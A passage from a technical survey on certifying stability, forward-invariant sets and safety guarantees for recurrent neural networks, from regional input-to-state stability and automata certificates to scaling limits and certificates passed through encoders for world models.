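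where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $P^{-1}$. The influence of the starting state fades, and what remains is proportional to the largest input. This is regional input-to-state stability, because it holds only for starting states in the ellipsoid and inputs up to $\delta$. With no input, the state converges to the origin and the ellipsoid is a certified region in the usual sense.

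A large region stays forward-invariant only under small inputs. The neuron $x^+ = 0.5x + 0.7\,\mathrm{dz}(x) + u$ has an attractor at 0 and, without input, a basin from −3.5 to 3.5. For $a$ between 1 and 3.5, the interval from $-a$ to $a$ is forward-invariant exactly when the inputs stay within $0.7 - 0.2a$. This limit is 0.3 for $a = 2$, 0.1 for $a = 3$, and zero at the edge of the basin. The matrix inequalities give the exact limit here, with $\alpha^2 = 1.2 - 0.7/a$. For networks with many neurons they are usually conservative, as Frank and colleagues acknowledge.

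### Training with a regional guarantee

Frank and colleagues impose these conditions during training. They add a barrier term to the prediction error: the negative logarithm of the determinant of each constraint matrix, where the matrix's sign is chosen to make it positive definite. This term grows without limit as the network approaches the edge of the allowed set, which pushes training back inside.

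A gradient step can still violate the conditions, so the training procedure checks them after every pass through the data. If a condition fails, the procedure keeps the network's weights and uses a convex solver to look for new certificate matrices. If the solver finds none, the procedure restores the previous weights. Training has to start from a network that satisfies the conditions, and the paper gives a method for constructing one. The user chooses $\delta$, and training determines the ellipsoid.

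They tested the method on a simulated system with two states and two deadzone neurons, using 900 trajectories of 50 steps, some of which diverge. They trained three networks with the same number of neurons: one with the regional constraint, one with a global constraint and one with no constraint.

| Constraint during training | Test error (normalized) | Reproduces diverging trajectories | Guarantee |
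|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 0.00057 | Yes | An ellipsoid that bounded inputs cannot leave |
| None | 0.0016 | Yes | None |
| Global | 0.016 | No | Bounded trajectories from every state |

The globally constrained network could not reproduce the diverging trajectories. Its constraint makes the inequality for $V$ hold at every state, which rules out divergence, as in the globally stable models discussed earlier. The true system has no global certificate, because when both neurons are active it multiplies the state by about 1.10 at every step along one direction.

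The comparison with the unconstrained network needs more caution. The unconstrained network can represent everything the regional one can, so the regional network's lower error must come from training, perhaps because the barrier kept it away from poor solutions. The table gives one result per method, on a system guaranteed by design to satisfy the regional conditions. Frank and colleagues leave tests on real data to future work.

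### A different map for every symbol

Some networks read symbols, such as letters, instead of continuous signals. A network of the form $h^+ = \tanh(Wh + u_\sigma)$ then has one map for each symbol $\sigma$, and the input sequence determines the order of the maps. Control theorists call this a switched system.

Stability of each map alone doesn't make the switched system stable. Take the linear maps

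$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying either map twice in a row sends every state to zero. But when the maps alternate, $(0,1)$ goes to $(2,0)$ and then to $(0,4)$, and the state grows without limit.

A common quadratic Lyapunov function rules this out, because the same function $z^\top P z$ decreases under every map and therefore under any order of symbols. For linear maps, this requires $A_\sigma^\top P A_\sigma \prec P$ for every $\sigma$, a set of linear matrix inequalities in one unknown $P$. For a $\tanh$ network, $z$ can be the difference between two trajectories driven by the same text. Each step multiplies this difference by $DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. If one $P$ satisfies $(DW)^\top P (DW) \prec P$ for every $D$ that can occur in a forward-invariant region,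 the network is contracting there.

Bugaud (2026), in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, uses forward-invariant sets to prove that a network correctly classifies strings of every length by whether they belong to a regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognize by moving between finitely many states as it reads symbols. Bugaud's certificate is a set of hidden states that the network cannot leave, whatever symbol it reads, and on which it accepts with a positive margin.

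Such a set can exist only if the language has an absorbing accepting state, one that the automaton never leaves. If a string brings the network into the set, the network accepts every continuation of that string, and a correct network can do this only if the language contains every continuation. "Strings with at least one b" is such a language, but "strings with an even number of b's" is not, because one more b always changes the answer.

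Bugaud verified 109 of 110 models, with up to 70 hidden units, by finding a common quadratic Lyapunov function. A training method designed to produce these certificates succeeded in all 350 runs on 42 patterns with an absorbing accepting state, but in at most 7% of runs on 12 patterns without one. The low rate is due to the training method, since the baseline reached 63% to 100% on such languages. The converse of the theorem, that every language with an absorbing accepting state has a certifiable network, remains open, and Bugaud has only experimental evidence for it.

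*Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* reports related certificates computed from the weights alone. The certified networks stayed correct on strings of a million symbols, 66,667 times the training length. But among gated networks, the test certified only one of 20 GRUs and none of 20 LSTMs. It also certified some incorrect networks when they were too small for their task. The test is therefore a useful screen but not a proof, and even for the larger networks some of its preconditions rested on experiments.

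### Boxes and polytopes

Boxes are the simplest sets to check because interval bounds give the exact range of each neuron after one step of $h^+ = \tanh(Wh + u)$. To find an invariant box, one can start with a small box and repeatedly enlarge it to cover its images under all symbols. Bugaud calls this Kleene iteration and reports that it converged in about 14 rounds.

The one-neuron network can recognize strings with at least one b if a gives input 0, b gives input 3, and the network starts at −0.9575 and accepts when $x \ge 0.5$. The first b moves the state to 0.795. From there, a leads to 0.920 and b to 0.9998, so the box grows to the interval from 0.795 to 0.9998. The next round extends the upper end to 0.9999, and the box then stops growing at that precision. Every later state lies inside it, so the network keeps accepting whatever symbols follow.

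Some stable maps have no invariant box. For example, the map from the first section rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 5%, so it turns every box into a tilted one that does not fit inside the original. A regular octagon is invariant, because the rotation maps it onto itself and the shrinking moves it inward.

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) used polytopes (bounded sets with flat faces) to analyze a ReLU network with seven recurrent units. The network receives noisy evidence for 50 steps and then has 50 steps to output a choice between left and right. The researchers aimed to prove that it always chooses correctly when all the evidence stays within a given range.

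They compute which states the network can reach, using polytopes to represent sets of states. One polytope can split into many at each step because different ReLUs switch on in different parts of it. To stop the splitting, they move a polytope's faces outward until it contains its own image. The enlarged polytope is then invariant while the input stays in the same range, so if it is safe, it needs no further computation. The invariant holds for only one phase of the task, since the input changes when the response phase begins.

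With invariants, the method settled 27 of 30 evidence ranges within 100 minutes each, compared with 23 without them. On the other three, the number of faces reached about 100,000 within 15 steps. Another representation of the same sets settled those three in half a second each, so the choice of representation matters as much as network size. The computations also use floating-point solvers, and the paper describes their rounding errors as insignificant but does not bound them.

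*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) checks only the faces of a box to certify that a continuous-time system with a neural controller stays inside it. If the motion points inward on every face for every allowed disturbance, the state can't leave the box. A change of coordinates allows tilted boxes, and one simulated trajectory of the box's corners gives a family of nested invariant boxes. The paper demonstrates the method on a system with eight state variables. In discrete time, the check must also cover the interior of the box.

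### Networks that must keep switching

If a set is invariant for all inputs, no input can move the network's state out of it. Many networks, such as a memory that stores the latest command, must be able to switch between states in response to inputs. Experiments suggest that these states can still be very stable.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained networks of 20 $\tanh$ neurons with noise added to each neuron's input. The noise pushed the active neurons into saturation, where small changes in input have little effect. The hidden states formed tight clusters, eight for one of the languages, and each symbol moved the network from one cluster to another, as in an automaton. Merging equivalent clusters gave the smallest automaton for the language. The networks were trained on strings of at most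 100 symbols but stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million, while a standard LSTM began to fail. After random perturbations, the states returned to the expected clusters within a few steps.

These are simulations, but they suggest a possible proof. It would use one set for each state of the automaton, rather than a single set that the network stays in under every symbol, and show that each symbol maps each set into the correct next one. With eight clusters and three symbols, this would take 24 one-step checks. By induction, the network would then follow the automaton on strings of any length.

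The one-neuron memory has such a certificate for continuous inputs. The upper set is the interval from 0.707 to 1, and the lower set is its mirror image.

- Inputs between −0.533 and 0.533 keep the state in whichever set it occupies.
- Any input below −2.89 moves it from either set to the lower one.
- Any input above 2.89 moves it from either set to the upper one.

The neuron therefore stores the latest strong command through any sequence of weak inputs. No single set in Bugaud's sense could certify this, because a later strong command can always change the answer.

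Linked sets can also handle the even-or-odd language. In one example, two neurons both receive $2(h_1 - h_2)$ from the previous state. The symbol a adds −2 to the first neuron's input and −6 to the second's, while b adds 2 and −2. Requiring each neuron's state to lie between 0.9 and 1 in absolute value gives four boxes, three of which matter.

| Present box | Number of b's so far | Next box after a | Next box after b |
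|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | Even | Both negative | First positive, second negative |
| First positive, second negative | Odd | First positive, second negative | Both positive |
| Both positive | Even | Both negative | First positive, second negative |

All six transitions hold for every state in each box. The tightest is the second row after a, where the first neuron's input is at least 1.6 and its next state is at least 0.92. Therefore, if the network starts with both neurons negative, it counts correctly forever.

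The sets need not come from one-step checks if the input changes slowly. Ashwin and Ceni prove that the state can follow a predictable sequence of attractors if each symbol repeats often enough and its attractors lie inside basins of the next symbol's map. Certified regions for constant inputs are useful again in this case. For example, if $V$ shrinks by at least 10% per step in a region $V \le c$ under the current symbol, and the smaller region $V \le c/100$ lies inside the next symbol's certified region, then 44 repetitions are enough to bring any state from the first region into the next symbol's certified region.

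Too many repetitions can also erase a memory. In a two-neuron example from Ashwin and Ceni, one symbol's map has two attractors and the other's has only one. About 30 repetitions of the second symbol are enough to send all states to the same side, so the network's state no longer indicates where it started. A certificate for such a network has to include an upper limit on repetitions.

Each map could have its own Lyapunov function instead of sharing one. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains neural networks for this purpose, but for systems whose state determines when the map changes. For a network that reads text, the proof would also have to cover every order in which the symbols can arrive.

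Not every architecture can have linked sets of this kind. State-space models update their hidden state linearly, and *Metric Automata Theory* shows that they can't robustly recognize the flip-flop language, in which the network has to remember the latest command. With a stable linear update, the memory of that command fades over a long run of neutral symbols, and a linear update that prevents this fading also preserves every error. A nonlinear update can pull the state back to a stored value, but the nonlinearity also makes certification difficult.

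Even with linked sets, some inputs fall between those that must leave the memory unchanged and those that must switch it. In the one-neuron memory, a single input of −1 moves the state from 0.9575 to 0.72, from which it recovers, but three in a row flip it. A certificate can cover these inputs if it assumes a limit on how often they occur. If at least two steps without input follow each −1, the state returns to the interval from 0.7 to 1 every time. With only one step without input between them, the state slowly drifts down and eventually flips.

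## Can certificates reach hidden states of realistic size?

Most systems certified so far have fewer than a hundred state variables. Larger hidden states face one theoretical limit and several practical ones.

### What the undecidability theorem rules out

*The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2001) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every rational matrix $A$, whether the simple network $x^+ = \mathrm{sat}(Ax)$ converges to the origin from every state. Here $\mathrm{sat}$ clips each entry to the interval from −1 to 1. The proof builds networks that simulate Turing machines, with the digits of the hidden state storing the contents of the tape. A stability test would therefore decide whether a Turing machine halts from every starting configuration, and Hooper had shown in 1966 that no algorithm can do this.

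The question stays undecidable even when only starting states in the box $[-1,1]^n$ count, as *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) points out. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) extends the theorem to ReLU networks, since $\mathrm{sat}(v) = \max(0, v+1) - \max(0, v-1) - 1$.

But the theorem is about one algorithm for all networks. For any particular stable network, a proof exists and a blind search will find it. Blondel and colleagues give the search:

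1. Check that $A$ is Schur stable.
2. Apply the network repeatedly to the whole box $[-1,1]^n$, and stop when the image lies strictly inside the box.

From then on no neuron saturates, so the network is linear and converges. If $A$ is the two-by-two Jacobian from earlier, the search stops after two steps, when the image fits within ±0.4 in one coordinate and ±0.01 in the other.

The search never ends for some unstable networks, and nobody can compute in advance how long it will take for stable ones. For infinitely many $n$, some stable $n$-unit network takes more than $2^n$ steps to bring every state to zero, and the same holds with any computable function in place of $2^n$. Korda similarly concludes that no formula can bound the size of the sum-of-squares program a stable network will need.

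These hard cases were deliberately constructed. If $A$ is symmetric, as in a classical Hopfield network, Schur stability implies convergence from every state. Korda also generated random linear systems controlled by ReLU networks, and a quadratic certificate existed for every stable one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because those networks had no biases and so no second attractor to keep out of the region. For trained networks, the amount of computation required is the more likely obstacle.

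### How the cost grows

The table gives the computational requirements for a network $x^+ = \sigma(Wx + b)$ with $n$ units. The memory figures are for a standard interior-point solver that stores half of a dense symmetric system at 8 bytes per entry. The sum-of-squares row is for ReLU units and a fourth-degree $V$, so the polynomials have $2n$ variables.

| Method | What the table counts | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
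|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic function, matrix inequality | Solver memory | 17 kilobytes | 106 megabytes | 1 terabyte |
| Sum of squares | Solver memory | 0.45 gigabytes | 20 petabytes | $2 \times 10^{24}$ bytes |
| SMT solver or branch and bound | Boxes after halving every side once | 1,024 | $10^{30}$ | $10^{301}$ |
| Listing linear regions | On-off patterns of the ReLUs | 1,024 | $10^{30}$ | $10^{301}$ |

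The memory needed to solve the matrix inequality grows with the fourth power of the number of hidden units, $n$, and the number of operations grows with the sixth. With 1,000 units, one step of the solver takes about $4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or about half a day at $10^{12}$ operations per second.

The last two rows are not forecasts. dReal and α,β-CROWN both split boxes, but they don't always have to, and one pass of bounds through 1,000 units takes only about a million multiplications per output. *NAIS-Net* (2018) counts $2^n$ possible one-step maps for a ReLU network, but only a few of them may apply in a given region of states. Still, checking was already difficult at ten state variables, where *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* had to limit the size of the learned $V$ so that the solver could check it.

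Researchers now often study networks beyond the middle column. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) analyzes a learned model of a 40-dimensional chaotic system, though its certificate covers how far ahead the model predicts, not a basin. Hannagan (2026) studied a recurrent core with 4096 neurons. The matrix inequality for a plain network of that size would need about 280 terabytes.

Finding the best ellipsoid takes most of the computation. Checking a given one requires factoring a single matrix with $2n$ rows, which takes less than a second for 4096 neurons at the same speed. The quadratic function from the linearization is also quick to compute. The method starts from $P = Q$ and repeatedly replaces $P$ by $P + A^\top P A$ and then $A$ by $A^2$. Ten rounds take seconds and add up 1,024 terms of the series for $P$. It is therefore already practical to compute a small certified ellipsoid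 at this size.

How small is the real question. Take a $\tanh$ network whose weight matrix stretches no vector by more than a factor of 2 and whose Jacobian at the fixed point at least halves every vector. The curvature of $\tanh$ adds at most $0.385\,\|Wz\|^2$ to the next deviation, so

$$\|z^+\| \le 0.5\|z\| + 1.54\|z\|^2,$$

which certifies a ball of radius 0.32 for any number of units. A push that shifts every unit by the same amount $\delta$ has length $\delta\sqrt n$. The ball therefore allows a shift of 0.10 per unit with 10 units, 0.03 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. Part of this loss comes from the bound, whose worst case puts the whole push on one neuron.

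### Cheaper matrix conditions

One way to reduce the computation is to replace "positive semidefinite" with a stronger condition that is easier to impose. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and requiring diagonal dominance instead turns the semidefinite program into a linear program. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) develops this idea and a weaker condition that allows the coordinates to be rescaled first.

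For a pendulum with six links and twelve state variables, the rescaled version found a region of attraction in 26 seconds, while the full sum-of-squares program took 1,527. With more than twelve variables, the full program ran out of memory, but the rescaled one handled 22 variables in 21 minutes. The rescaled version's region was smaller, at 0.79 times the width per dimension, which in twelve dimensions leaves 6% of the volume.

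Diagonal dominance would probably be more restrictive for dense networks. The $n \times n$ matrix with $1 + a$ on its diagonal and 1 everywhere else is positive definite for every $a > 0$, but it is diagonally dominant only if $a \ge n - 2$, and rescaling doesn't help. With 100 units, $a$ has to be at least 98. The gap also grew with dimension in tests on random quartic polynomials with every coefficient present. With the rescaled condition, the estimated minimum over the unit sphere was −5.05 in 10 variables, where the true minimum was −1.92, and −25.8 in 25 variables, where it was −3.7. Solving a sequence of linear programs, each in better coordinates than the last, can close some of this gap. These methods don't reduce the number of monomials, so a fourth-degree $V$ for 100 ReLU units still produces 70 million equations.

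Sparsity can shrink the Gram matrices. If the variables form a chain and each interacts only with its neighbors, a fourth-degree polynomial in 1,000 variables needs 999 Gram matrices with 6 rows each instead of one with 501,501. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) uses such blocks inside a training loop and reports 1.7 gigabytes of memory where a dense version takes 160. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi, 2019) describes sparse Lyapunov functions for linear systems that a solver found up to about 80 times faster, as long as every group of interacting variables had fewer than 15 members. It also warns that the equations linking the blocks can cancel the gain.

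An ordinary trained network has a full weight matrix, so all its units form one group and using blocks doesn't make the problem smaller. Even when the weights link the units in a chain, the next states of two neighboring units depend on four current states, so the decrease condition needs larger blocks than $V$ does.

Faster solvers may help certify networks with larger hidden states. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), a solver running on graphics processors can solve certain semidefinite programs whose matrices have 170 million rows within minutes. It stores the unknown matrix as a thin matrix times its transpose, which works if a low-rank solution exists. But the matrix $P$ of a Lyapunov function $V$ has full rank because $V$ is positive in every direction, so this result doesn't directly apply.

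### Certificates assembled from small subsystems

Another approach splits the hidden state into parts $x_1, \dots, x_l$ and gives each part its own function $V_i$. Suppose that, as long as every part stays in its own region,

$$V_i(x_i^+) \le \sum_j g_{ij} V_j(x_j)$$

for some nonnegative numbers $g_{ij}$. If the matrix $G$ of these numbers has all its eigenvalues inside the unit circle, there are positive levels $p_i$ with $Gp < p$ in every entry. The set where $V_i \le p_i$ for all $i$ is then forward-invariant, and all the $V_i$ shrink to zero. This is a small-gain condition. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) relies on conditions of the same kind to find systems whose Lyapunov function splits into small parts.

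Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, tried a continuous-time version on ten coupled Van der Pol oscillators with a total of 20 state variables. They trained a small network $V_i$ for each oscillator and used dReal to check inequalities involving one or two oscillators at a time. Then they lowered the ten certified levels together until the coupled system passed verification.

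The result is a certificate in a dimension where, as they note, checking the whole system at once is out of reach. However, in the sparser of two connection networks, the levels had to drop to between 27% and 33% of their uncoupled values, and checking took 5 to 13 hours. In the denser one, two sizes of $V_i$ kept 21% and 23%, and a third failed. Sum-of-squares functions kept 15% and 9%. All the coupling strengths were below 0.1.

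Couplings in a trained recurrent network are usually not weak. Take $n$ $\tanh$ units without bias and let every weight be $g/\sqrt n$ with a random sign. For large $n$, the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is close to $g$ in absolute value, so the origin attracts nearby states for $g$ up to about 1. If each unit is its own subsystem, the best available inequality is

$$|x_i^+| \le \frac{g}{\sqrt n}\sum_j |x_j|,$$

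and the largest eigenvalue of $G$ is $g\sqrt n$. The proof then requires $g < 0.1$ with 100 units and $g < 0.032$ with 1,000. Taking absolute values throws away the cancellation between positive and negative weights, which is what keeps the network stable. Plain squared distance over the whole state works up to about $g = 0.5$.

Repeated structure greatly reduces the computation this approach needs. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reduces a large system to a minimal one that still needs checking. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) proves that subsystems in equivalent positions can share a certificate, so one check per class is enough. A network built from identical modules could benefit, but ordinary training gives every unit different weights. *LyZNet* also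 requires the user to choose the parts, and lists automatic discovery of them as future work.

### Restricting the proof to a subspace

The activity of a large trained network often stays close to a low-dimensional subspace, which could make exact methods practical again. In a three-dimensional subspace, 1,000 ReLUs produce at most about 167 million linear regions, compared with up to about $10^{301}$ in the full state space. Branch and bound with 100 intervals per axis needs a million boxes in three dimensions.

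A proof inside the subspace says nothing about pushes out of it, and those are the typical ones. If a push has a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, only 0.3% of its squared length lies in a given three-dimensional subspace, on average. The left-out directions can also be unstable. In the two-unit network

$$y^+ = \tanh(2y), \qquad z^+ = \tanh(1.5z),$$

every trajectory with $z = 0$ and $y > 0$ converges to $(0.9575, 0)$. If $z$ starts at 0.001 instead, the state ends at $(0.9575, 0.859)$. Recordings with $z = 0$ would lie exactly on a line and give no hint of this. The Morse graph of compressed video frames has the same gap.

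To close it, let $y$ be the state's coordinates in the subspace and $z$ the rest, both measured from the fixed point. The proof then has to show three things about the set where $V(y) \le c$ and $\|z\| \le r$.

1. For every $z$ with $\|z\| \le r$, $V(y)$ falls by at least a fixed amount per step until it is below a small level, and then stays below it.
2. Throughout the set, $\|z^+\| \le \rho\|z\| + e$ with $\rho < 1$ and $e \le (1-\rho)\,r$.
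3. Some certified ellipsoid in all $n$ dimensions contains every state with $V(y)$ below the small level and $\|z\|$ slightly above $e/(1-\rho)$.

The first two conditions keep the state in the set and bring it to the ellipsoid, and the third completes the proof. $e$ measures how far the network pushes a state out of the subspace in one step, so a large $e$ means the subspace was a poor choice.

The arithmetic looks manageable. Condition 2 requires bounding how much the network stretches the left-out directions, which takes one matrix factorization per box. For a million boxes and 1,000 units, that is about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or minutes on a graphics processor. Some networks satisfy condition 2 by design. In $h^+ = (1-a)h + aMN^\top\tanh(h)$, where $0 < a < 1$ and $M$ has only three columns, the part of the state outside the span of those columns is multiplied by exactly $1-a$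 at each step.

Whether the left-out directions contract after ordinary training is an empirical question, and one result from Wang suggests they may not. Wang trained a symmetric network and a standard recurrent network on the same 40-dimensional system. The symmetric network recovered the system's full set of growth and decay rates almost perfectly, but the recurrent network failed to, which Wang attributes to the extra modes of its hidden state.

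### A result that would settle the matter

The decisive experiment would train networks of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 units on the same ordinary memory task, with dense weights and no stability penalty. For each attractor, it would report the largest push that a certificate covers, after an exact recheck, and the smallest push that a thorough search finds to dislodge the state. If the certified push stays above about half the dislodging push at 1,000 units, certificates have reached hidden states of realistic size. If the ratio keeps falling as units are added, whatever the certification method, large networks will have to be trained for certification from the start.

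## Does a certified basin of the model support a safety claim about the world?

Suppose a recurrent network models a machine, and someone has certified a region of its hidden states. The certificate covers only the network. Three more facts would turn it into a safety claim about the machine:

1. No forbidden state of the machine corresponds to a hidden state in the region.
2. The machine's present state does correspond to a hidden state in the region.
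3. Everywhere in the region, the network predicts the machine's next state closely enough.

Once the forbidden states are described in the network's coordinates, checking the first fact is a matter of geometry, and a learned Lyapunov function can take those states into account from the start. The second depends on sensor accuracy. If a measurement can be off by a distance $s$, the measured state must lie at least $s$ inside the region's edge. The third is the hardest to establish, and the first difficulty is deciding how closely the model must match the real system.

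### How much model error a region tolerates

Let $f$ be the network's map with attractor $x^*$, and let $F$ be the machine's true one-step map in the same coordinates. Suppose that $f$ sends every state within $c$ of $x^*$ to a state within $r$, where $r < c$, and that the two maps differ by at most $e$ throughout this region. Then

$$\|F(x) - x^*\| \le \|f(x) - x^*\| + \|F(x) - f(x)\| \le r + e.$$

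If $e \le c - r$, the machine's next state is also within $c$ of $x^*$, so by induction the machine never leaves the region. The error can change arbitrarily at every step as long as it stays within the bound. Varying inputs also move the next state, so their effect counts against the same margin.

For the neuron $x^+ = \tanh(2x)$ with its attractor at 0.9575, the margin depends on the radius as follows.

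| Radius $c$ | Radius $r$ after one step | Error margin $c - r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| 0.3 | 0.092 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.234 | 0.266 |
| 0.7 | 0.484 | 0.216 |
| 0.9 | 0.843 | 0.057 |

The margin peaks at a radius of about 0.52 and falls to zero at 0.9575, where the region reaches the unstable point at 0. So a larger certified region can be more fragile. Most methods for finding Lyapunov functions are designed to certify the largest region possible, which is the wrong target if the model is only roughly right. Publishing the margin for a series of nested regions would be more useful.

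Model error also weakens the certificate's convergence guarantee. If the machine always lands 0.05 below the network's prediction, its state settles at about 0.896, where $\tanh(2x) - 0.05 = x$. With errors of up to 0.05 in either direction, every state that starts within 0.9 of the attractor ends up within about 0.062 of it, but may never get closer. With errors of up to 0.2, a state that starts within 0.5 is only guaranteed to end up within about 0.28.

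A rare large error does less harm than these figures suggest. Once the state is within 0.062 of the attractor, a single error of 0.88 still leaves it within 0.9. The margin matters most for states near the edge and for errors that persist. Errors in a model of a machine often persist. For example, a worn bearing changes the motion at every step.

### Where an error bound could come from

A low average error on test data doesn't give $e$. As with the decrease condition, dense samples are enough only with a bound on how much the error can change between them. Suppose one step of the network and one step of the machine each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2. If the samples for the neuron lie 0.02 apart, every state is within 0.01 of a sample, and the error at that state can be up to 0.04 larger than at the nearest sample. That is most of the 0.057 margin at radius 0.9.

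The calculation needs about 90 samples in one dimension and about $3 \times 10^{19}$ in ten dimensions. It also needs a bound on how sharply the real machine responds to small changes. No finite set of measurements can prove such a bound, so it has to come from physics or engineering, for example from a known limit on the force of the wind.

### Carrying a certificate back through an encoder

So far the network and the machine have shared coordinates. A trained network's hidden state usually has no direct physical meaning, so "the network's error at this state" needs a definition. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, give two. Let an encoder $E$ turn the physical state $x$ into a hidden state $E(x)$. The forward condition requires

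$$\|E(F(x)) - f(E(x))\| \le \gamma$$

for every $x$ in the relevant domain. Taking a real step and then encoding must give nearly the same result as encoding and then taking a model step. The backward condition compares the two in physical coordinates, by choosing one physical state for each hidden state.

The transfer of a Lyapunov function takes one line. Suppose that $V(f(z)) \le \rho V(z)$ with $\rho < 1$, and that $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

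$$V(E(F(x))) \le V(f(E(x))) + L\gamma \le \rho\,V(E(x)) + L\gamma.$$

If $V(E(x)) \le c$, its next value is at most $\rho c + L\gamma$, which is at most $c$ when $c \ge L\gamma/(1-\rho)$. This is the same error margin as before, with $r = \rho c$ and $e = L\gamma$. Every sublevel set from $L\gamma/(1-\rho)$ up to the largest that fits inside the domain is therefore forward-invariant for the physical system, and $V$ eventually falls to about $L\gamma/(1-\rho)$. The physical system moves in discrete jumps, so the bounds on $V$ must also hold wherever a jump can land.

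A barrier function works similarly, but certifies that the system stays safe, not that it converges. It is a function $h$ on hidden states with $h(f(z)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(z)$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so a state with $h \ge 0$ keeps $h \ge 0$. With model error, the physical system stays in the set where $h(E(x)) \ge -L\gamma/\alpha$. This guarantees safety only if no unsafe physical state has the same hidden state as a state in this set.

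Lutkus and colleagues tried the Lyapunov version on a simulated cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables. They trained an encoder to two dimensions, a model of the dynamics there, a controller and a Lyapunov function. Their estimates were $L = 25.6$, $\gamma = 0.0183$ and $\rho = 0.85$, so $V$ settles to at most 3.13, while the largest usable level is 6.71. The certificate guarantees only that $V$ falls by about half from the edge of the region, and that guarantee would disappear if $\gamma$ rose to about 0.039, roughly twice the estimate. They estimated the constants and checked the conditions on a grid of states, which they say isn't a rigorous verification. In simulation, the system converged from a much larger set of states and came much closer to balance than the theory predicts.

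Their other example involves no training and gives a cleaner result. One car must stay at least 4.5 units from another that drives at constant speed, while an unknown disturbance pushes it with a speed of up to 1. They reduce the six state variables by hand to three, the relative position and the controlled car's heading. Here $\gamma$ is the bound on the disturbance, $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, so the margin is 0.5 and the controller aims for a distance of 5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, the distance stayed above 4.5. The example works because someone knew the physics, could bound the disturbance, and chose an encoder that keeps the one quantity safety depends on.

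### What the encoder leaves out

When the model has fewer hidden variables than the system has physical ones, $E(x)$ can be near zero while $x$ is far from zero. The cart and pole could in principle drift away from zero without changing $V$. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) use this gap to prove an impossibility result.

An encoder for a cart and pole might keep only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so a model of the pole alone can be exact. The system is safe if the cart stays on a track that extends 2 meters to each side. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same pole angle but different starting positions and speeds of the cart. The hidden states and model errors were identical throughout, but one cart ran off one end of the track after 1.8 seconds and the other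 ran off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. No function of the hidden state and control input can tell the two runs apart, so a certificate or alarm built on them can't tell whether the cart is still on the track.

Not every discarded variable is fatal. If its effect on safety dies out or stays bounded, a certificate can survive at a price. Mootz and colleagues call the price the fiber defect. It is the largest drop in true safety between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same hidden state. They work in continuous time, where a barrier's margin for model error is again $L\gamma/\alpha$, and add the defect $D$. The certificate is useful only if the barrier can exceed

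$$\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + D.$$

Both terms were estimated for encoders trained on the cart and pole, half of them with an extra loss that made the cart's position recoverable from the hidden state. The barrier cannot exceed 1.

| Encoder | Average model error $\gamma$ | Typical model-error term | Typical defect $D$ | Useful certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 of 29 |
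| Trained to keep the cart's position | 1.29 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 29 of 30 |

The plain encoders look slightly better on model error alone. All 59 controllers in the table kept the cart on the track, so a missing certificate didn't mean unsafe behavior. These results are estimates from samples, and the theory assumes an encoder that depends only on the present state; extending it to recurrent encoders is an open problem. A recurrent network can sometimes reconstruct a discarded variable from past inputs, but not if the variable never affects those inputs, as with the cart's position here.

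Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found the same failure in a world model, a network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change. Theirs was trained on camera images and guided a ball through a simulated maze containing a block at a random position. The block was visible in the images, but the model's hidden state did not retain it. In 600 pairs of scenes, an action was dangerous with the block in one place and safe with it in another, and a safety check on the hidden state never distinguished the two scenes.

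The threshold of this check was set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, and on test data it accepted 1.8%. But among dangers that the block caused, it accepted 15%. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels reduced this to 3%, and its check refused 16% of safe actions instead of 30%. A probabilistic guarantee over all dangers can hold exactly while the error rate for one kind of danger is much higher.

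### Verification through an autoencoder

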